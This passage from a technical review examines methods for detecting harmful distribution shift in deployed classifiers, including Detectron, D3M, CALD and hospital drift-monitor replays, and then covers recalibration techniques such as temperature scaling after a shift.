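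Some evidence suggests that the disagreements point to real errors. On the photographs, accuracy on the inputs where all models still agreed rose with each model added, so the inputs that Detectron set aside first tended to be ones the classifier got wrong. But all three shifts were harmful, so the detection rates show that Detectron has high power to detect harmful shift, but not whether it also flags benign shift.

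Detectron also needs the training data and new rounds of training for every batch. A model that trains for too many rounds learns to disagree on everything, including reference batches, so the difference between those and the batch being tested disappears. Ginsberg and colleagues warn that the test may miss harmful shifts if the classifier comes from an underspecified class of models. This could happen with a very simple model if fitting the training data leaves it no freedom to answer differently elsewhere. Training then cannot produce a disagreement, even where the classifier is wrong.

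In *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold*, Saragih, Cao and Balaji (2025) train a generative model to produce neural network weights directly. They report that it detects harmful covariate shift better than the closest comparable baseline.

### D3M

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, avoid both the retraining and the need to keep the training data. Their method, D3M, has three stages:

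1. Train: give the classifier a last layer that outputs a normal distribution for each class score instead of a single number.
2. Calibrate: for a reference batch, draw many sets of predictions from these distributions and measure how often each set differs from the classifier's usual predictions. Keep the highest rate, and repeat this for many reference batches.
3. Deploy: compute the highest rate for the deployment batch in the same way, and raise an alarm if it reaches the 1 − α quantile of the reference rates.

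Random draws from the last layer alone mostly reproduce the usual prediction, so D3M adjusts the class probabilities with a temperature setting and then samples a class from them. The sampled class differs from the usual prediction 10% of the time if an image's adjusted probabilities are 90% and 10%, and 40% of the time if they are 60% and 40%. The disagreement rate therefore roughly measures the classifier's average uncertainty, which makes D3M closer than Detectron to a test on the classifier's outputs.

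The guarantees concern an idealised D3M that searches every model with a low error rate on the reference distribution. In this theory, a shift is "deteriorating" if some such model disagrees with the classifier more often in use than on reference data. A harmful shift always produces this disagreement if P(y|x) is unchanged and the true labelling rule belongs to the model class. The true rule then makes no errors on reference data and disagrees with the classifier wherever the classifier is wrong.

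The opposite claim, that disagreement implies harm, is much weaker. Nguyen and colleagues derive it on the condition that the rise in disagreement is at least

2(κ + ε)

where ε is a small error rate on the reference distribution and κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any set of inputs. But the inputs on which two models disagree are one such set, so the rise in disagreement cannot exceed κ. The condition as stated can therefore never hold for a real shift. Disagreement shows that the classifier's accuracy is in doubt, but the classifier may still be right.

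A further theorem limits alarms when no low-error model disagrees with the classifier more often in use. With enough deployment inputs, the alarm rate is at most

γ + (1 − γ) × O(exp(d − nε₀²))

for a chosen γ no larger than α. Here n is the number of labelled training examples, d measures the flexibility of the model class (its VC dimension), and ε₀ is a margin for the gap between measured and true error. With ε₀ = 0.05, the exponent is negative only if n exceeds 400d, and d can be in the millions for a large network. The theorem also defines a benign shift by disagreement rather than accuracy. It gives no protection if a shift makes other models disagree while the classifier stays accurate.

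On the three datasets from the Detectron experiments, D3M's detection rates with 50 examples were 74% for CIFAR-10.1, 99% for the tissue slides and 69% for the heart disease records. The heart disease rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points over ten runs, so a hospital could easily end up with a much weaker monitor than the average suggests. The comparison with other methods gives D3M an advantage, because it used a 10% significance level, while the figures for the other methods match those that Ginsberg and colleagues obtained at 5%.

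D3M's most useful experiment used records from general internal medicine wards and a model that predicted death within 14 days. Nguyen and colleagues trained the model on records from before 2018 and monitored it on later half-years. Its performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms, fewer than the other methods did. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added growing shares of patients outside that range, which clearly lowered its performance. All the methods detected this harmful shift, so D3M's advantage on these records was that it raised fewer alarms under benign shift.

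### CALD

Tabular foundation models need a different approach. These networks, such as TabPFN and TabICL, learn from millions of synthetic tables. They then take a labelled table and some new rows as input and predict the new labels in a single pass, without further training. Retraining a second copy that disagrees would be impractical. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, fine-tune only the decoder, the last part of the network, which turns an encoding into class probabilities. Their method is called CALD, and it works as follows:

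1. Set aside an anchor set of labelled reference rows that are not in the labelled input table.
2. Take a reference batch and store the model's predictions for it.
3. Fine-tune the decoder for 50 steps to predict the anchor labels correctly and to contradict the stored predictions on the batch.
4. Record the loss on the anchor set, then reset the decoder.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for K reference batches. Their anchor losses form the calibration record.
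6. Do the same for the deployment batch, and raise an alarm if its anchor loss is below the α quantile of the record.

An unusually low anchor loss counts as evidence of a shift. If the batch resembles the anchor set, the decoder has to be right about some rows and contradict itself on similar ones, so the anchor loss stays high. If the batch lies elsewhere, the decoder can do both. Let g_a be the gradient of the anchor loss, g_e the gradient of the disagreement loss and η the learning rate. One step changes the anchor loss by approximately

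−η‖g_a‖² − η⟨g_a, g_e⟩

If ‖g_a‖² is 1, the anchor loss falls at a fifth of its normal speed when the inner product ⟨g_a, g_e⟩ is −0.8, and at its normal speed when the inner product is 0.

For a single-layer decoder, the inner product is an average over all pairs of one anchor row and one batch row. Each pair contributes the similarity of the two encodings, multiplied by a term that depends on the model's predictions and the anchor label. This average resembles the third sum in the MMD formula. CALD accounts for the prediction task through the term for predictions and labels, but it still responds to where the batch lies in the encoding.

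The false-alarm rate is at most

α + 1/(K + 1)

If nothing has shifted, the deployment loss is equally likely to have any rank among the K + 1 losses. With α = 0.05 and K = 50, this limits the false-alarm rate to 7.0%. The limit does not apply under benign shift, because the inputs have still shifted.

### Fourteen datasets

Nguyen and colleagues compared CALD with 15 other detectors on seven tabular datasets and seven image or text datasets, first converting the images and text into encodings. They called a shift harmful if it lowered TabPFN's accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, the amount that sampling error could plausibly explain. The table gives the share of 128-row deployment batches that raised an alarm, with thresholds set at the 5% level. "Top probability" is a score based on the model's highest class probability for each row. The averages weight every dataset equally.

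| Shift | Change in accuracy (points) | CALD, TabPFN | CALD, TabICL | Top probability | BBSD | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, men to women | +9.4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Readmission, emergency to elective patients | +2.3 | 92% | 100% | 36% | 60% | 100% |
| Product reviews, new reviewers | −1.5 | 8% | 13% | 22% | 25% | 34% |
| Credit default, university to graduate school | −2.8 | 100% | 24% | 45% | 24% | 100% |
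| Income, other US states | −3.1 | 2% | 58% | 47% | 29% | 100% |
| Bank marketing, before and after the 2008 crash | −4.4 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Faces, hair colour and sex paired differently | −4.5 | 73% | 3% | 37% | 36% | 46% |
| **Average, benign** | | 53% | 43% | 55% | 53% | 83% |
| Online comments that mention identity groups | −7.4 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 61% | 91% |
| Tissue slides, new hospital | −8.9 | 19% | 100% | 97% | 94% | 100% |
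| Birds on unusual backgrounds | −11.6 | 46% | 99% | 100% | 88% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | −12.4 | 100% | 99% | 96% | 89% | 68% |
| Heart disease, new hospital | −15.6 | 71% | 71% | 74% | 81% | 100% |
| Photographs to art and sketches | −27.9 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forest cover, higher ground | −83.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Average, harmful** | | 77% | 95% | 95% | 88% | 94% |

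Nguyen and colleagues conclude that CALD has the best trade-off between detecting harmful shifts and ignoring benign ones. With TabICL, it detected 95% of harmful batches and raised alarms on 43% of benign ones, while MMD raised alarms on 83% of benign batches. But CALD's lead over much simpler methods is small. The top probability alone detected harmful shifts equally often on average and raised alarms on 55% of benign batches. With TabPFN, CALD raised alarms on benign batches about as often as this score did and missed many more harmful shifts.

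The cut-off of 4.8 points also affects what counts as a mistake. In the bank marketing data, accuracy fell by less than that, from 90.2% to 85.9%, but the error rate rose by nearly half. In the face photographs, the error rate nearly doubled, from 4.8% to 9.2%. A hospital would probably want an alarm for an increase of either size. CALD failed more clearly on the readmission data, where it raised an alarm on nearly every batch even though the model had become slightly more accurate.

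The way the learning rate was chosen weakens the evidence that CALD rarely raises alarms on benign shifts. For each dataset and model, the researchers compared three learning rates and kept the largest one at which the difference between reference and shifted anchor losses had a stable sign. This requires data already known to be shifted, which a hospital would not have, so the false-alarm bound does not cover the results in the table. The method fell back on the smallest learning rate in four cases: the first income dataset with both models, the second with TabPFN, and the faces with TabICL. These cases had four of CALD's five lowest alarm rates on benign shifts. In all four, the anchor loss usually rose under the shift, and CALD ignores a rise. A learning rate fixed in advance gave similar average detection performance, with false-alarm rates close to the bound when nothing had shifted.

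The theory does not fill this gap. The separation theorem states that the expected anchor loss is lower under a sufficiently severe shift, provided the encodings of shifted rows are nearly unrelated to those of the anchor rows. Nguyen and colleagues estimated this condition on ten benchmarks, and it held on none. They then measured the gradients directly and found that disagreement interfered less with the anchor task on shifted batches in nine of the ten datasets, as the theory predicts. The effect was weakest or reversed for CIFAR-10.1 and the heart disease records, where the anchor losses also barely separated.

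CALD's signal grew with harm in some controlled tests. As the share of birds on unusual backgrounds increased, accuracy fell and detection improved steadily. In a simulation with two variables, CALD hardly responded to a small harmless shift in the inputs, but larger harmless shifts triggered detection. Across real datasets, the signal is a poor measure of harm. With TabPFN, the average anchor loss changed five times as much on the readmission data, where accuracy rose, as on the tissue slides, where accuracy fell by 8.9 points.

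As with any test on unlabelled data, concept shift with unchanged inputs leaves the alarm rates of all three methods at their false-alarm rates.

### When the model ignores a changed feature

Tests on several views can detect changes that are irrelevant to the classifier. Detectron, D3M and CALD measure a shift through one model. This helps when the model rightly doesn't use a feature, such as a text marker in the corner of an X-ray, but it is a weakness when the unused feature affects the labels.

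Suppose the pneumonia classifier flags every image with an opacity and does not use the patient's age. Opacities appear in 20% of images at any age. Among patients with an opacity, 90% of younger patients have pneumonia but only 50% of older ones do, because opacities in older patients more often have other causes, such as heart failure. Among patients without an opacity, 2% have pneumonia. If the share of older patients rises from 20% to 60%, accuracy falls from 94.8% to 91.6%, and the share of flagged patients who don't have pneumonia rises from 18% to 34%.

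The distribution of opacities has not changed. If the classifier's encoding contains nothing else, its distribution has not changed either, so D3M and CALD can raise only false alarms. Detectron trains new models on the full input and might do better if age is part of that input, but not if age appears only in the hospital's records. A test on recorded age would detect the change easily. The change is a covariate shift in age and opacity together, but a concept shift for a model that uses only opacity, because the relationship between opacity and the label has changed.

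The two approaches therefore complement each other, but combining them is not simple. Nguyen and colleagues propose a detector with two signals, which raises an alarm only if CALD does and the model's confidence has also fallen by more than a set amount. The fall in confidence is

average probability given to the true label on reference data − average top probability on the batch

Under strong assumptions, this difference approximates the fall in accuracy. One assumption is that the model's confidence stays accurate on the most severely shifted inputs, which nobody can check without labels. The second signal can only remove alarms, so the false-alarm bound still holds without any correction for multiple tests. But both signals come from the same model. In the example with older patients, opacities are as common and the model is as confident as before, so neither signal would respond.

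Requiring a harm test to confirm every alarm from the other views would reduce alarms on benign shifts, but would also suppress the correct alarm on age. A hospital could instead use the harm test to decide which alarms to investigate first, and label a small sample of images before dismissing any other alarm.

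## Evidence from deployed systems and their records

Evidence from classifiers in use comes in three forms. In live monitoring, a monitor runs alongside a working classifier and staff respond to the monitor's alarms. In a replay, researchers feed stored records through a monitor in their original order and check when it would have raised an alarm. After a classifier has failed, a case report reconstructs what went wrong.

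A case report describes the mammography update that tripled a recall rate. The review *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* mentions, second-hand, that a widely used sepsis-alert system had to be switched off during the COVID-19 pandemic because it could not adapt to a changed mix of patients. Such reports establish that a failure happened, but not whether a test on the inputs would have given earlier warning. Finding that out requires running the test on the system's records. Badea and colleagues cite a project that comes close to live monitoring, in which an ensemble of monitors assesses a brain-bleed detector in real time.

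The four hospital studies below are all replays. They used real records, but no staff received the alarms.

### CheXstray

In *CheXstray*, Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022) built a monitor that combines three feature views of chest X-rays into one score: metadata (such as age, sex, X-ray exposure and beam direction), an autoencoder's encoding of the image, and the classifier's predicted probabilities. Every day, the monitor compares the last 30 days of data with a reference set. It uses the KS statistic for continuous values and a chi-squared statistic for categories, and ignores the p-values, which the researchers found noisy.

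These statistics have different scales, so the monitor standardises them before adding them up:

score = Σ αᵢ (ψᵢ − ζᵢ) / ηᵢ

Here ψᵢ is the statistic for feature i, ζᵢ and ηᵢ are its mean and standard deviation over 30-day windows from the reference period, and αᵢ is its weight. If the KS statistic for age has a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.01, a value of 0.07 standardizes to 3 and, with a weight of 0.2, adds 0.6 to the score. CheXstray reverses the sign, so its score falls when the data drift from the reference set.

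Each weight is the absolute correlation between a feature's statistic and the classifier's accuracy across windows with known labels. The classifier did well in all the ordinary reference windows, so Soin and colleagues added images that were hard for it to classify. The weights therefore depend on the problems the classifier had in the past. If a feature hardly varied in that period, such as the scanner model in a hospital with one scanner, its correlation with accuracy is hard to estimate.

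The replay used 11,509 images from 2014 in PadChest, a collection from a Spanish hospital, with the 2013 images as the reference set. The monitor's score did not visibly fall on the unaltered stream, so the researchers altered the stream themselves. In one trial, they added side-view images to a stream meant for frontal ones. The AUROC, here the probability that an image with a finding ranks above one without it, fell from above 0.9 to about 0.85, and the monitor's score fell to about −4. When only side views remained, the AUROC fell to about 0.75 and the monitor's score to about −8.

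In another trial, images that were hard for the classifier replaced the stream from June onwards. The weighted score fell further when the images were harder, while an unweighted average barely differed between streams. But the weights had come from hard images chosen in much the same way, so the weighted score had an advantage it might not have with an unfamiliar change.

A third trial added children's X-rays that had no metadata. The score fell sharply, but the AUROC for pneumonia fell much less. Soin and colleagues still consider the alarm appropriate, because regulators do not usually clear such classifiers for use on children.

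### The successor and the pandemic

In *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024) tested a revised monitor, MMC+, on a naturally occurring shift. They replayed 90,581 chest X-ray studies taken at Massachusetts General Hospital between July 2019 and June 2021. They trained a classifier for nine findings on the first three months of data and used the next three as the reference set. The remaining 18 months included the arrival of COVID-19.

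MMC+ keeps the formula but replaces the test statistics with distances between distributions. The encoding now comes from MedImageInsight, a general medical image model. To remove differences due to luck, the monitor draws two random subsets U and V of the reference set, each as large as the current window W, and computes

distance(U, W) − distance(U, V)

It repeats this 20 times and uses the average. The spread of the 20 values gives an uncertainty range, which widens when few images arrive. A higher score now means more drift.

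Merkow and colleagues derived the alarm threshold of 10 from Cantelli's inequality, under which a variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 exceeds t with a probability of at most 1/(1 + t²), whatever its distribution. For a 1% limit per window, t is √99, or about 9.95. The limit depends on a correct mean and standard deviation, and three months contain only three non-overlapping 30-day windows.

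Such a high threshold makes false alarms unlikely but lets large changes go unnoticed. Metadata, encoding and outputs each carry a third of the weight, so if only one of them shifts, it has to rise 30 standard deviations above its usual level to bring the total to 10. A single metadata field has to rise even further. Like the average p-value discussed earlier, this score suits shifts that affect every view.

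The pandemic was such a shift. The score was steady in January and February 2020, rose rapidly in mid-March and stayed high until the end of the records. All three views rose together, so this replay provides little evidence that combining them detects more than a single view does.

The true start of the change is unknown, so the researchers used 10 March, when Massachusetts declared a state of emergency, as a proxy. Of the 479 daily windows from that date onwards, 27 scored below 10, all within the first 30 days. If the score rose steadily, the first alarm would have come around 6 April, almost four weeks after the declaration. Much of this delay comes from the 30-day window, because even on 24 March half of the window covered days before the declaration. Moving the assumed start to 30 days after the declaration removes all 27 misses but turns three correct alarms into false ones.

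None of the 234 windows before 10 March exceeded the threshold, but this is limited evidence against false alarms. Only 69 days passed between the end of the reference period and 10 March, and the other windows ended in months that the researchers had used to train the classifier or set the score's normal level. The 69 days also cover only part of one winter, which is too short to show how the score responds to ordinary seasonal changes.

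The table shows how often the AUROC for each finding stayed within three standard deviations of its reference mean.

| Finding | Score below 10 | Score 10 or above | AUROC during the pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 71.1% | 4.9% | Fell and stayed low |
| Lung opacity | 82.5% | 10.0% | Rose from May 2020 |
| Collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) | 90.7% | 38.5% | Rose slightly |
| Other pleural findings | 97.9% | 48.7% | Rose, then dipped |
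| Pneumonia | 90.7% | 50.7% | Rose slightly |
| Fluid in the lungs (edema) | 84.5% | 81.0% | Moved both ways |
| Tubes and other devices | 100% | 83.6% | Moved both ways |
| Fluid around the lungs | 100% | 88.5% | Moved both ways |
| Air around the lungs (pneumothorax) | 100% | 100% | Fluctuated widely, as before |

A high score therefore meant that accuracy had become less predictable, and for some findings accuracy had improved. The AUROC for an enlarged heart was also outside its usual range in 29% of the windows where the score was too low to raise an alarm, although some of these probably came from the weeks after 10 March when the score was still rising.

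Metadata were most useful for explaining the change. The share of images taken from front to back rose from under 20% to over 40% by mid-2020. The heart looks larger in these images, which makes an enlarged heart harder to judge. The share of images from portable machines also rose, from 28% in the reference set to 51% afterwards. The rise in front-to-back images may not fully explain the changes in accuracy, since Merkow and colleagues date that rise to around June and the first changes in accuracy to mid-March.

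Separate monitors for different parts of the hospital gave different results. In the emergency room, the score rose and stayed high. In an outpatient operating room, the uncertainty range widened as fewer patients came, and then no images arrived for 50 days. When images resumed, there was no lasting shift. A single monitor for the whole hospital could hide this difference.

Four of the researchers work for Microsoft, which develops monitoring software, and a patent application for the monitor is pending. A replay by an independent group would make the results more convincing.

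### Accuracy and input tests in Mississauga

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore and colleagues followed a classifier for 14 findings at Trillium Health Partners, a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The classifier's AUROC, averaged over the findings, remained stable through the first wave. But an MMD test that combined an image encoding with the classifier's outputs detected the arrival of COVID-19, though late, and also detected the end of the first wave.

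Averaging explains part of this. When Kore and colleagues increased the share of patients from one hospital site, the average scores changed by less than 3%, while the F1 scores for individual findings changed more. In Massachusetts, some findings became easier to classify and others harder, and such changes can cancel out in an average. The AUROC also doesn't depend on the classifier's cut-off, so it can stay the same while the number of wrongly flagged patients rises.

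The two hospitals' monitors also used different reference data. MMC+ compared every window with the same three months of 2019, so its score stayed high as long as the data differed from that period. The test in Mississauga compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from another, with a 30-day gap between them. A moving reference set like this detects the start and end of a wave, but it can stop raising alarms once both periods contain the change, even if the classifier has never been validated on the new data.

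In further trials, the researchers tested how many images are needed to detect a change in the mix of patients by replacing part of a batch with images from one group. With 500 images, the combined test's p-value never fell below 0.1 for an increase in men. With 4,000, it fell below 0.05 when images from men replaced 40% of the batch, which would raise the share of men to 70% if it had been half before. A hospital with 250 images a week would need 16 weeks to collect 4,000, and could miss even this change in a smaller batch. The pandemic was easier to detect and required only 500 images.

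The test was also more sensitive to some groups than others. Replacing 5% of a batch with patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to raise an alarm, but it took 30% for patients over 65. The younger group made up 6% of patients, so replacing 5% of the batch nearly doubled its share, to about 11%. Replacing 30% raised the older group's share from 62% to about 73%. The groups' original shares cannot fully explain the difference in sensitivity, because the test detected an increase in inpatients, who were already the majority, more easily than an increase in outpatients. Kore and colleagues warn that a monitor may protect some groups of patients less well than others.

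### Mortality predictions in Toronto

Hospital records can shift because of what doctors choose to measure. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, replayed the records of 143,049 patients from seven hospitals in the Toronto area. Their model used 91 features, mostly from laboratory tests, imaging reports and admission data, to predict death in hospital within two weeks. The monitor used a single view, applying an MMD test to the model's outputs.

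The monitor found shifts between age groups, in patients admitted from nursing homes or other acute care centres, and between academic and community hospitals, but none between men and women. It also found two shifts at one hospital, in 2015 and 2018, after changes in how often doctors ordered D-dimer and BNP tests, which help to diagnose blood clots and heart failure. The paper is inconsistent about which shift came first. Two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, in February 2015, but the monitor found no shift at either. Because it used only the model's outputs, this suggests that the new test had little effect on the predictions, though the laboratory values may still have changed.

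Some of the shifts reduced model performance. After the changes in BNP and D-dimer testing, the AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases, and the BNP change lowered it by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. These drops might not have shown up in the AUROC for all patients.

A long window can dilute a short change. Comparing the whole pandemic period with earlier records showed no shift in these data, but 14-day windows revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave.

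Subasri and colleagues also used alarms to decide when to update the model, which worked better in their replay than updating at fixed intervals. The best version retrained on the previous 60 days of data and used a p-value cut-off of 0.01. They report that this version raised the AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with a model that never changed.

The reported AUROC gain is hard to believe. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or less, barely better than guessing, yet the paper elsewhere reports 0.75 to 0.87 for the main diagnostic groups. The number may be a misprint and is not a sound basis for estimating the benefit of updating. The researchers also tried many settings for the update schedule, the amount of data and the cut-off. Choosing the best of them on the same stream would make the gain look larger than a hospital could expect.

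### Faults in the data pipeline

Businesses outside medicine also wait for labels. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) give three examples in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*. A bank may learn of a fraud only when a customer disputes the charge, a subscription service learns only after a period of inactivity that a customer has left, and a lender learns of a default months after making the loan. Engineers therefore watch for changes in the inputs, although these changes are only weakly related to losses in accuracy.

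A change in the recorded inputs may also come from a software fault. Suppose a music service predicts which subscribers will cancel. 10% of its users are inactive, and 60% of them cancel, compared with 5% of active users, so zero activity is a strong warning sign. A faulty database join then records zero activity for a random half of all users. The group with zero recorded activity grows from 10% to 55% of users, and only 15% of its members cancel. P(y|x) has changed even though users behave as before, because x is the recorded activity.

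Leest and colleagues simulated both kinds of change with a public dataset from a music service. They compared two ways of estimating the model's F1 score without new labels. Reweighting by the density ratio assumes covariate shift. Optimal transport matches new rows to labelled reference rows and assumes the labels have stayed the same while the recorded inputs changed. The table gives the average error of each estimate and, for comparison, the average error from assuming that nothing has changed.

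| Change | Assume no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users become less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Faulty join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well under the change it assumed but made the estimate worse under the other change. When both changes were present, the engineers would have been better off using the old F1 score.

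The remedy is another kind of metadata, a log of how the software produced each input. If the log shows that a join failed for half the rows, engineers can erase the same fields in half of the labelled reference rows. They then reweight these rows using only features that the fault did not affect, and run the model on them. Comparing this run with one without the fault shows how much accuracy a repair would restore, which helps engineers choose what to fix first.

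Leest and colleagues report that separating the two sources generally improved both estimates on real datasets, which included loans and trip durations. But they introduced the faults themselves, and their main experiments assumed that engineers had already identified each one. The study supports keeping such logs, but it does not measure how well they work in a running business. Its datasets are also tables, so it does not show how the method would apply to text classifiers or to filters on language model inputs.

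### Alarm burden and uncertain labels

In the Massachusetts replay, 452 daily windows exceeded the threshold after the declaration, all because of one event. If each triggered an alert, staff would get one every day for well over a year. A usable monitor would have to report the event once and then send no more alerts about it until someone had investigated. Merkow and colleagues showed that replacing the reference set with images from late 2020 brought the score back to its normal range. This stops the alerts without changing the classifier, so it is safe only after somebody has checked the classifier's accuracy on the new data.

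Monitors based on p-values would have been more troublesome, as Merkow and colleagues found when they also replayed the images through an MMD test and through separate KS and chi-squared tests with a Bonferroni correction. Both approaches regularly raised alarms when there was no substantial shift. Repeated testing caused some of these alarms, and the large number of images in each 30-day window caused others.

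Nobody investigates the alarms in a replay, so only live monitoring can show what share of them lead to action and what the investigations cost. Both figures also depend on what the hospital has agreed to do after an alarm, and Badea and colleagues note that current guidance calls for a declared response.

Even the accuracy figures in these replays are uncertain, because software produced many of the labels. A language model extracted the findings from radiologists' reports in Massachusetts, and an older text-processing program did so in Mississauga. If radiologists described lungs differently during the pandemic, the measured accuracy could change even if the classifier performed as before. In PadChest, radiologists began to replace software as the source of labels in early 2014, just as the CheXstray replay began.

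Labelling a small sample by hand avoids this problem only if the sample has the same mix of patients as the hospital currently sees. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that checks 90 men and 10 women every month. If the classifier is right for 92% of men and 80% of women, the estimated accuracy is about 91%. If nine in ten patients were later women, the true accuracy would fall to 81%, but the estimate from the old sampling plan would still be 91%. An alarm triggered by changes in recorded sex would alert the hospital that the plan needs to change.

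The published events are also a narrow selection. Merkow and colleagues say that clinical sites seldom share labelled examples of drift, and three of the four hospital replays depend on the same pandemic. The pandemic changed patients, procedures and equipment use within weeks and on well-known dates, while a software update that slightly alters the images from one scanner leaves no such public record.

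## Recalibration and other corrections after an alarm

After an alarm, the hospital may find that its classifier still ranks patients sensibly but gives them the wrong probabilities. For example, of the patients given a 95% probability of pneumonia, only 75% might have it. Recalibration adjusts the probabilities and leaves the rest of the classifier alone, so it takes less work than retraining. However, different kinds of shift need different adjustments, and the wrong one can make the probabilities worse.

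### Calibration and temperature scaling

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of 100 predictions with a confidence of 80%, 80 should be correct (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*). Confidence here means the probability the classifier gives to the class it predicts.

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions. Suppose one bin holds 150 images, with an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 90%, and the only other bin holds 100 images, with an average confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 60%. The ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 percentage points.

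A classifier can have a low ECE without being useful. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, a classifier that gives every patient a probability of 10% has an ECE of zero. Researchers therefore often also report the Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and true labels.

Temperature scaling is the most popular way to recalibrate a neural network. It divides the network's logits, the scores from which it computes the probabilities, by a single number T, the temperature. With two classes, a probability p has the logit z = ln(p/(1 − p)), and the new probability is

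p′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−z/T))

A temperature T above 1 moves every probability towards 50%, and one below 1 moves it away. With T = 2, for example, a probability of 95% becomes 81% and 70% becomes 60%. No prediction crosses 50%, so the classifier's accuracy stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes a predicted class.

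The hospital chooses T by minimising the log loss on a labelled calibration set. In an experiment by Guo and colleagues on photographs in 100 classes, this reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible adjustment, which multiplies the logits by a full matrix, instead raised the ECE to 25.5%. It overfitted because it had about 10,000 parameters and only 5,000 calibration images.

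### Why the temperature can be wrong after a shift

Guo and colleagues assume that the calibration and test images come from the same distribution. This matters because, as Mattei and Loureiro show, the best temperature makes the average log loss implied by the adjusted probabilities equal the log loss observed on the calibration set. Only this average has to match, so the probabilities can still be too high for one group of patients and too low for another.

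Suppose the classifier gives every prediction a confidence of 95%, but classifies only 85% of images from scanner A and 65% of images from scanner B correctly. Scanner A produced 80% of the calibration images, so overall accuracy is 81%, and the best temperature is about 2, which lowers the confidence to 81%. If scanner B's share then rises from 20% to 50%, accuracy falls to 75% but the adjusted confidence stays at 81%. The temperature should now be 2.7. This is a covariate shift, since the chance of pneumonia given the image has not changed. Even before the shift, the adjusted confidence was too low for scanner A and too high for scanner B.

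*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) measured the problem on photographs with 16 kinds of artificial corruption at five strengths, and on advertising records with corrupted entries. It compared temperature scaling with an ensemble, which averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks, and with dropout, which averages the predictions from many runs of one network with random parts switched off. Each cell in the table gives the median ECE over the corrupted datasets, followed by the upper quartile.

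| Data | No correction | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.7%, 28.8% | 4.9%, 18.0% | 3.4%, 17.4% | 3.7%, 11.0% |
| ImageNet | 10.2%, 16.4% | 7.2%, 12.9% | 4.3%, 10.9% | 3.2%, 5.3% |
| Advertising records | 9.7%, 13.5% | 11.3%, 14.9% | 8.5%, 11.6% | 10.0%, 14.1% |

Ovadia and colleagues found that temperature scaling still helped on the photographs, but it left confidence off by at least 18 percentage points on a quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets. On the advertising records, temperature scaling was worse than no correction. They also found that an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger one.

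### Recent measurements on real shifts

Artificial corruptions may not represent a change of scanner well. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models for eight tasks and tested them on real shifts. The test data included mammograms from other scanners (for classifying breast density), chest X-rays from another hospital, and retinal photographs from other countries.

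The most consistent correction for a single network was temperature scaling with photographs of textures added to the calibration set. The researchers added about one texture for every ten ordinary images and split its label evenly among the classes. This improved calibration under shift even for mammograms and X-rays, which look nothing like the textures. It did at least as well as a method designed for shift that gives each image its own temperature. Among methods that used the textures, the researchers found no significant differences between the types of adjustment.

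In the scanner example, if the hospital adds 100 texture photographs to 1,000 calibration images, and the classifier is 95% confident about them too, the fitted confidence falls from 81% to 78%. That is closer to the 75% accuracy after the shift but 3 points too low for the reference images. Roschewitz and colleagues found the same trade-off on several datasets. The textures contain no information about the new scanner. They probably help because networks tend to be overconfident after a shift, so lowering their confidence usually brings it closer to their accuracy. If a shift made the images easier, lowering confidence would make calibration worse. The researchers also chose the ratio of one texture to ten images after seeing results on the shifted data, so the benefit could be somewhat smaller on an unfamiliar shift.

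The advice is different for ensembles. They were better calibrated than single networks under shift, whichever correction was used. With three networks, the best approach was to fit an ordinary temperature to each and then average their probabilities. Adding textures often made an ensemble's calibration worse on both shifted and ordinary images. Fitting the temperature after averaging improved calibration for ordinary images on most datasets, but worsened it for shifted ones.

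Classifiers built on large pretrained models were also substantially better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch, and an experiment with networks of different sizes indicated that the pretraining was the reason. Another option is to discourage overconfidence during training by softening the labels and rewarding less certain predictions. Without any later correction, these two techniques together halved the ECE on two of the photograph datasets, but they brought no consistent benefit after recalibration.

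### Weighting the reference images

Unlike these corrections, importance weighting uses the hospital's new images. It gives each labelled reference image a weight equal to its density ratio, as in the earlier estimate of accuracy, and then fits the temperature or a new classifier to the weighted data. In the scanner example, images from scanner A get a weight of 0.625 and those from scanner B a weight of 2.5. The weighted accuracy is 75%, so the fitted temperature is 2.7, the correct value.

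As before, P(y|x) must stay the same and the reference data must cover the new inputs. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of recalibration for language models that grade answers, warns against concluding that P(y|x) has changed from one failed attempt at weighting, since the estimated weights may be wrong.

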